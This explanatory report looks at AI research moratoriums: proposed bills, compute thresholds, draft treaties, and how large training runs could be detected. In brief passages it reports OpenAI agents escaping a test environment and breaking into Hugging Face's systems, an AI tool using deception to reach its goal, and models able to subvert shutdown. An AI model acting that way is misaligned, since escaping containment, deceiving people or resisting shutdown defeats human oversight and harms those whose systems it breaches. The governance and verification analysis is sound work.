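# Why a moratorium on AI research is hard to enforce, and what could take its place

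## What is a moratorium on AI research, and who has called for one?

A moratorium on AI research, also called a pause, is a temporary halt to some of the work that makes AI systems more capable. A government can impose one by law, or developers or states can agree to one among themselves. It differs from a ban because it is meant to end, either on a set date or when a condition is met, though a moratorium whose condition nobody can meet is in practice a ban.

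Most proposals would restrict frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, but not spam filters or chess programs. Some would restrict only superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. In US politics, "AI moratorium" has also had a different meaning, a freeze on state AI laws. Republicans proposed a ten-year freeze in 2025, which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called "too blunt", CNA reported.

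### What a halt could stop

Despite the name, few of the proposed moratoriums would stop research in the ordinary sense of people (and increasingly AI systems) thinking up new methods and testing them in small experiments. A moratorium that did would have to cover universities, private computers and published papers.

Proposals for a moratorium usually target training, the stage at which a computer processes an enormous body of text, code and other data and adjusts the billions of internal numbers, or parameters, that determine what a model can do. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. A halt on training above a certain size would hold the most capable models roughly where they are while people continued to use existing ones. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for this kind of pause in 2023.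 In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it was not calling for a general halt to AI research or the withdrawal of products already on the market.

A halt on deployment keeps a finished model away from its users. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reports one example from mid-2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Such a halt does not by itself prevent the developer from building the next model. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, made a similar point in September 2026. He thought research was unlikely to slow but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The difference between halting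 deployment and halting research matters more than it used to, because developers now use their own models heavily. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A deployment halt that exempted use inside the company would do nothing about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work.

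Finally, a government can halt the construction of data centres, the warehouses of chips used to train and run AI models. This limits how much computing power companies will have in a few years, but it does not prevent them from training new models on the machines they already own.

### Compute, algorithms and data

Each kind of halt affects a different mix of the three inputs to AI progress. Compute is the processing power used to build and run a model. Algorithms are the methods, and better ones produce more capable models with the same compute. Data is what the model learns from, including text, code, images and, increasingly, the output of other AI systems.

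Regulators try to control compute first because it is physical. Chips have serial numbers and owners, and they use electricity. Algorithms are harder to control because they are ideas, which one engineer can explain to another in conversation.

The unit for compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of such operations in a training run. (FLOP per second, a speed, is a different quantity, and people often confuse the two.) A rule of thumb for the language models behind today's chatbots puts training compute at about six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or a fragment of one:

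training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. A bill now before the US House of Representatives would generally treat a system as "advanced" at 10²⁵ operations or more, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. This is a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a rule applies.

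Analysts convert operations into hardware by counting in H100-equivalents. The H100, a chip released by the American company Nvidia in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the numerical precision common in training. A chip two and a half times as fast counts as two and a half H100-equivalents. Large training runs never reach full speed because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of the maximum, a reasonable working figure, one H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days. That is 29 days with 10,000 H100s, less than three days with 100,000, and nine and a half months with 1,000. Applying a threshold therefore requires knowing both how many chips were used and how long they ran.

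The Future of Life Institute wrote in its 2023 answers that most researchers considered total compute a good proxy for a system's power. The proxy is imperfect because a system's power also depends on the other two inputs. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would need only an eighth of that in three years, and a threshold still set at 10²⁵ would miss it.

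### What enforcement takes

Without enforcement, which means detecting, stopping and punishing breaches and so deterring them, a moratorium is a request. Any enforceable halt needs five things:

1. A line that can be applied. The company and the inspector must both be able to tell, before the work starts, which side of the line it falls on.
2. A way to detect breaches, and to do so early enough for someone to act.
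3. An authority with the legal power to order a stop and the practical means to bring it about.
4. A penalty that outweighs the gain. If a company keeps what it gained by cheating, and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed four times the gain.
5. Cover over everyone able to breach the rule. Otherwise the work carries on with whoever stands outside it, and those inside have a reason to leave.

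The fourth is harder than the arithmetic suggests, because a company that expects to win a decisive lead may see the gain as almost unlimited. A fine imposed after the dangerous system exists also comes too late to protect everyone else.

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the US Senate, which would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. The bill covers any site that meets either of two definitions. The first is a site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. The second is a site above 20 megawatts of peak power that either can feed 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. An inspector with access to the building could check the second definition in an afternoon. To detect violations, the bill would give the Secretary of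 Energy authority to issue subpoenas, demand written answers and inspect sites.

The bill contains no fine or prison term, and the only sanction it spells out is that the secretary may make future permits depend on compliance. To address AI development abroad, it would ban exports of American computing hardware to AI data centres in any country without comparable laws. That would put more pressure on countries that depend on American chips than on a country that makes its own.

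The bill's halt would have no expiry date. It would last until Congress had passed laws on, among other things, federal review of AI products before release, job losses, electricity bills and union labour, and had expressly lifted the halt. This is a moratorium by the definition above, but it could last for decades if Congress were deadlocked.

### The calls for a halt, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, made the idea of a moratorium widely known. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released its GPT-4 model eight days earlier. The letter's signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the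 labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols.

Nobody could have enforced this pause. It covered systems "more powerful than GPT-4", a threshold nobody could apply. The institute responded to that objection a few days later by suggesting that a pause could instead apply to training runs above some amount of compute. The signatories did ask for new regulators and for the tracking of large pools of computing power, but they wanted these set up during the pause, and a verifiable pause would have needed them from the first day. The institute acknowledged that this work would take longer than six months.

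No major developer stopped. Musk, who had signed, launched xAI that July. In June 2026, Dawn reported that researchers' earlier calls for a pause had met with little success. Amodei was among those who saw little sense in a pause at the time. In remarks published in Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he later explained that the models of 2023 could not operate coherently as autonomous agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks.

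The next large appeal, also from the Future of Life Institute, was aimed at superintelligence and had no six-month limit. The institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. It was published on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, to Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the early count at more than 50,000. The institute's own pages have since shown both 71,390 and 134,015, so the exact number is unreliable.

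The newsletter called this prohibition a moratorium, which is the right word because it has conditions for ending. But the statement names nobody to judge whether either condition has been met. Companies also kept training larger models, and they could deny that they were breaching the statement because it concerned a kind of system that did not yet exist. In February 2026, Lord Hunt, a former British minister, urged the UK in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* to lead the way to an international agreement. He noted that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, but Hunt saw no sign that the companies could or would arrange one themselves.

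The developers themselves took up the subject that summer. On 4 June Anthropic proposed a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprinted it with 1,224 signatories, including about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The Institute for Progress later put the total at more than 1,300. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

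The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, meaning deliberately limiting its speed. They said this was needed because every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to stop, so the request is more modest than the one made in 2023. It is also better informed, because these tools are largely what the earlier letter lacked. Some who want a full halt found it too modest. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, accused the signatories of soft-pedalling. He argued that if experts disagreed this badly about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

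In early September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to coordinate, in a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability but not a halt to training, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has set safety rules. That day the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial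 superintelligence* (2026), and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

No coordinated halt has followed any of these appeals. The closest was a pause by one developer, OpenAI, in response to its own accident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training, Axios reported. The company also deactivated a research model involved in the attack. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release of 3 September, Sanders's office recalled that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised in earlier years to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and charged that none had taken meaningful steps to back up the promise. OpenAI's pause is some evidence against that charge, but the company chose when to begin and end it.

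## What exactly would be forbidden?

A law can restrict what an AI system can do, how much computing is used to train it, or the buildings that hold the chips. Together, the two bills Senator Sanders introduced in 2026 restrict all three.

### A line at capability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of their press release, defines this as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". A system would also count if it could destroy or disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government.

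The definition had been wider three weeks earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range" of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model that same day. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, the early wording would arguably have banned a product already on the market. The new wording probably avoids that, but it does not settle how to measure whether a system qualifies. The press release lists no domains and does not specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or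 with the best specialist in each field.

Individuals who broke the ban, or tried to get round it, could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as forced dissolution, in which a company loses its charter and permanently stops doing business. Senator Bernie Sanders's office compared these penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. They are severe enough to outweigh most commercial gains, provided a court can establish that the ban covered the system.

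A capability line targets what people fear, does not need updating whenever chips or algorithms improve, and allows an enormous model that only forecasts the weather. But a developer probably could not know before training whether a model would cross it, so the definition would be more useful for prosecuting a violation afterwards than for deciding whether to start a training run. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but not which practical skills it will have. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the field has no reliable method for predicting when dangerous capabilities will appear. A developer could stop partway and test the half-trained model, but Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap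 and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, object that tests for dangerous capabilities miss the failures nobody has thought of. Some capabilities, such as the ability to overthrow a government, also cannot be tested safely by letting the model attempt them.

According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign. The difference matters because an outright ban on systems that can deceive people could cover products already in use. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’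 AI* mentions recent disclosures from AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, including one about an AI tool that used deception to reach its objective.

Out-Law's main subject is a British bill that doesn't define the systems it targets by comparing them to human intelligence. The nonprofit ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law. The bill would curb the development of systems that could seriously damage national security through a capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This criterion is closer to the underlying worry, since an AI could surpass everyone at most subjects without threatening any government, but it is no easier to test in advance.

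### A line at training compute

For its temporary pause, the Sanders and Casar bill switches to a measurable threshold, covering systems whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more, Stan reported. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore shorten the pause by filling the posts quickly and approving minimal rules, or prolong it by leaving the posts empty.

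Permanent licensing would then require any company that builds or sells advanced AI to hold a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. It would also work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence.

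A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before a run begins, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour compute as the trigger because it is objective and because this advance knowledge lets an authority step in before an uncontrollable capability exists.

There is much less agreement on the number. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits in four draft agreements. Two were mentioned above, and the others are *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Three of the four drafts also limit the speed of a cluster (a group of linked chips), measured in operations per second (FLOP/s).

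| Draft | Training run: prohibited above | Training run: monitored or licensed above | Cluster: prohibited above | Cluster: monitored or licensed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

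Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, later listed it as a prohibition.

The highest prohibited level is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues set theirs low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and because they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Their limit is below the amount of compute used to train some models people already use. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so nobody could lawfully train the equivalent of either again by the same methods. A limit of 10²⁷ would allow runs 200 times as large as these.

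The speed limits also matter more than the table suggests. Miotti's prohibited level of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s corresponds to about 10,000 H100s. At 40% of maximum speed, the working figure used earlier, the largest lawful cluster would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher, which cuts the time to nine and a half months. Two drafts with the same training ceiling would therefore give a government very different amounts of time to notice a developer approaching it.

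### A line at buildings and power

Sanders's other bill, the Data Center Moratorium Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt the building and upgrading of data centres above 20 megawatts with certain power or cooling equipment, and of any site that develops or runs AI "at scale". Applying it would not require forecasting a model's abilities or counting its operations.

Megawatts are a poor guide to what a company can train. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts, so a new site just under the limit could hold roughly 20,000. Those chips could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about two weeks, and Sanders's September bill would impose its pause at that size. The undefined words "at scale" might or might not cover such a site. The limit's sponsor anticipated that a company might split one large data centre into several small ones, so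 sites under common control count as one if they are adjacent or "otherwise connected". A court would have to decide whether a fibre-optic cable between sites in two towns counts as a connection.

The bill's test for power and cooling does not depend on what the chips compute, so it could also stop a supercomputer for climate research. Companies could keep training AI in their existing data centres, but replacing a hall full of old chips with faster ones would presumably count as upgrading, since the bill treats server racks as part of the data centre. It is less clear whether replacing a broken chip with a newer one would count.

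The bill would require quarterly public reports on each site's energy and water use, noise, wages, financing and much else. The list does not include the models trained at each site, so the government could not learn from the reports whether AI was becoming more capable during the halt.

### Why a compute line erodes

How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate:

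compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ 3ᵗ

A result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, after three years. A fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would still forbid today's method of reaching that result but permit the more efficient one.

The lower levels in the table help, but not for long. All three drafts that set a lower level for training runs put it at a hundredth of the prohibited level. If algorithms improve threefold each year, they improve a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. A developer could then reach an ability that the prohibition ruled out on its first day, without a licence or any monitoring of the run.

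Small clusters also become a problem as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their maximum speed, these chips would take five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then after three years the same chips could produce the same result in 67 days.

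The threefold rate is an average over a period when people did nearly all the research. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year, the 10²⁴ result would take only 10²¹ FLOP after three years, and the hundredfold margin would last two years. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to automate much of AI development could speed up the search for better algorithms. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so the historical rate may well be too slow to use for planning.

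Averages also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut compute needs 7.2-fold on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Regulators have time to adjust to a steady decline, but may have almost none after a jump. A method outside today's kind of AI might even need so little computing that it would fall below any plausible threshold.

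The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise it, using a broad set of capability tests. If a new model matched an earlier one's scores with less computing, the panel would lower the limit, leaving a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its threshold without a full vote in Parliament. American lawmakers have been less willing to delegate. Senate bill S. 2938, from 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and would let the energy secretary change the definition by rule only with the approval of Congress, according to Congress Docket. If approval took two years, the computing needed to reach a given capability would have fallen ninefold by then.

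Lowering the limit gives more organisations the means to exceed it, which makes enforcement more expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten find that smaller facilities are also harder to detect. If the limit kept falling, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to exceed it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

### Exempting safety research and ordinary uses

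Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, though they acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their draft agreement would prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A method for training large models across many scattered computers could plausibly be banned for making verification harder.

But the halt they propose depends on some AI research going well. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include years of proven success in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. So the rules would have to separate alignment work from capability work, and the same work often advances both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. The technique grew partly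 out of safety research, but it also helped OpenAI turn a text-continuation program into ChatGPT, a product that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use.

The overlap between safety and capabilities research is greatest where AI does the research. Casar told reporters that the September bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Yet Anthropic's alignment researchers hope to automate alignment research, as did a team at OpenAI that has since been disbanded. An AI that can design and run experiments on how to make models safer can probably do the same for making them more capable. An exemption for safety work would therefore permit the system the rule is meant to prevent, but without one, developers would lose a tool that some of them are counting on. Scher and colleagues would give up that tool because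 they consider automated alignment research an irresponsible gamble, though they accept that it might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now.

Counting operations does not help here, because the count is the same whatever the purpose. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model, but developers use further training both to teach a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to make it a better programmer. The September bill raises the same difficulty. Removing a dangerous capability from an advanced model generally requires further training, which the department would have to distinguish from the paused development.

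Scher and colleagues propose a list of approved methods. Medium-sized training runs could use only those methods, and a novel algorithm would itself be evidence of forbidden research. Inspectors would then check methods, which they can observe, instead of judging researchers' motives. But new safety techniques are novel too, and unless somebody approved them quickly, the list would delay the research that is supposed to end the halt.

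Ordinary applications are easier to protect, up to a point. Casar said the September bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using today's models and would exempt systems built for a single application, such as self-driving cars. This exemption can work because a model that only steers a car cannot help design its successor. But a general assistant that helps a chemist look for drugs can also help a programmer build a better assistant, so the exemption cannot depend on how one customer uses it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a hospital could keep its current general-purpose assistant but could not expect a much better one.

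For changes made after training, Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capability, however little compute it uses, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. This would cover improvements that use too little compute to reach a compute limit, but the developer would again have to predict what a modification will do before making it. Scher and colleagues hope that their own restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, though they accept that the restrictions may have to be somewhat broad within the field.

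## Can large training runs be detected?

A limit on training compute can be enforced only if someone detects the runs that exceed it. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that breaches would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, and that the government would struggle even to list the companies and universities it should question.

That is still a fair description of small runs, but not of the largest. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the sites where such runs happen. The biggest in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Anthropic and Amazon's site at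 New Carlisle, which can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The hard cases are the runs in between, and how many of them matter depends on where the law sets its threshold.

### Why compute is the easiest input to watch

Chips are physical objects, and making advanced ones depends on a few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to an article in Mint by Fithian and two Berkeley colleagues. ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the calculating. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which joins logic to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung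 and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Packaging and memory plants are probably better places for an inspector than logic factories. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic production, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). An inspector in a logic factory would have to pick out the AI chips from a much larger number of other products, while nearly everything in a packaging plant would be of interest.

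Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A regulator could start with these five companies when compiling the list that Brookings thought would be so hard to make.

This concentration could fade, though probably not soon. Fithian told Nautilus that China has come closest to building the whole supply chain at home but still needs components from abroad. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a new way of making chips without enormous factories is unlikely in the near term, because new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature.

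### New chips and known facilities

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring facilities known to governments, and finding unknown ones. They expect the first two to remain manageable even if the limit is lowered substantially.

A register would track each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Governments would by default refuse transfers to unmonitored sites, and would halt production at any factory that refused tracking. A lower legal limit does not make the counting harder, because the register counts each chip individually. But it does make the theft of a lorryload more serious, because fewer chips are needed for a breach, perhaps only a few hundred.

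To monitor a known facility, a verifier must establish what its chips are doing. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would be on site, instruments would measure power and network traffic, and the verifier would rerun some of the work the operator had declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the overall approach as "compute accounting", in which the operator records every chip's activity and the verifier checks whether there is enough unexplained chip time for a prohibited run.

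The accounts have to be very exact if the legal limit is low. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours at the working figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a month, so a verifier who could explain 95% of its activity could still miss five such runs. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the unexplained 5% would take 16 years to reach the limit.

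*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers checks that chips are only doing inference, which means running a finished model. Its author would trust such checks to slow training substantially only with at least one of three safeguards. One is a proof that accounts for more than 95% of a chip's computation, and it is not clear that anyone can reach that level yet. The author knew of no prototype that met any of the three standards.

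Scher and Thiergart also concluded in 2024 that most verification technology needed years of research, though they thought physical access could often substitute for the missing technology. One of the methods they found most promising relies on the fact that training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. An inspector could limit the data rate between groups of chips, which would leave enough for answering questions but make large training runs inefficient.

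As a last resort, the operator can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable, but it also stops everything useful the chips were doing, which is a lot to give up because of uncertainty. They do not address how rival states would check each other's facilities.

### Hidden facilities

If every new chip went straight into a monitored building, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That search would have to cover the many chips companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, since Epoch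 AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at roughly a quarter of the world total.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That would put a rough but very high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch had located facilities holding about 15% of the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity by 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. So the earlier figure mostly reflected how much searching had been done. Epoch's researchers start with news, permits and company statements, then check satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.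 In Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, they judged one building to be operating because the motion of its cooling fans had left coloured traces in the image.

Satellite images reveal large data centres much more reliably than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite detection is reliable above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts.

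Four missed buildings are thin evidence for a detection limit that so much depends on. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on a single open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But cooling requirements are a physical reason to expect a limit somewhere near this one. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, which look odd on a small building. A 1-megawatt site can use air-cooled equipment like that found on hospitals and hotels, and a 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-metre container.

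Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Many other businesses also draw steady power.

Some large sites may be hard to recognise as well. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans visible from outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space. Deliberate concealment is a bigger worry, and Koopmanschap and Barten say it needs more study. They cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal.

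Whether a site too small to find is also too small to matter depends on the legal limit. For 1,000 H100-equivalents and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the sum is:

1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

The same calculation for other sizes and limits gives:

| Facility (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
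|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 7.9 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

The threshold for reliable detection by satellite is about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility a tenth of that size could break Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a month. Reaching Miotti and Aguirre's preferred limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would take about 80,000 H100-equivalents, eight times the detection threshold. The stricter limit leaves a wider margin of safety, but physical searches cannot enforce it.

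The true times may be shorter. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, with which an H100 can perform nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is about twice the peak assumed here and would cut the 29 days to about 15. But a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would not advance the frontier today, since it would use only a quarter of the compute that Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Such a run would become more dangerous as algorithms improved.

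### Training spread over many sites

Developers usually train a model on chips that sit close together, because the chips must constantly exchange data. Distributed training needs less communication, so chips in separate places can work on one model. Scher and Thiergart expect developers who face no restrictions to keep using a few large data centres. Under a prohibition, developers who violated it would have a reason to divide the work, and several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together complete a large run. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres.

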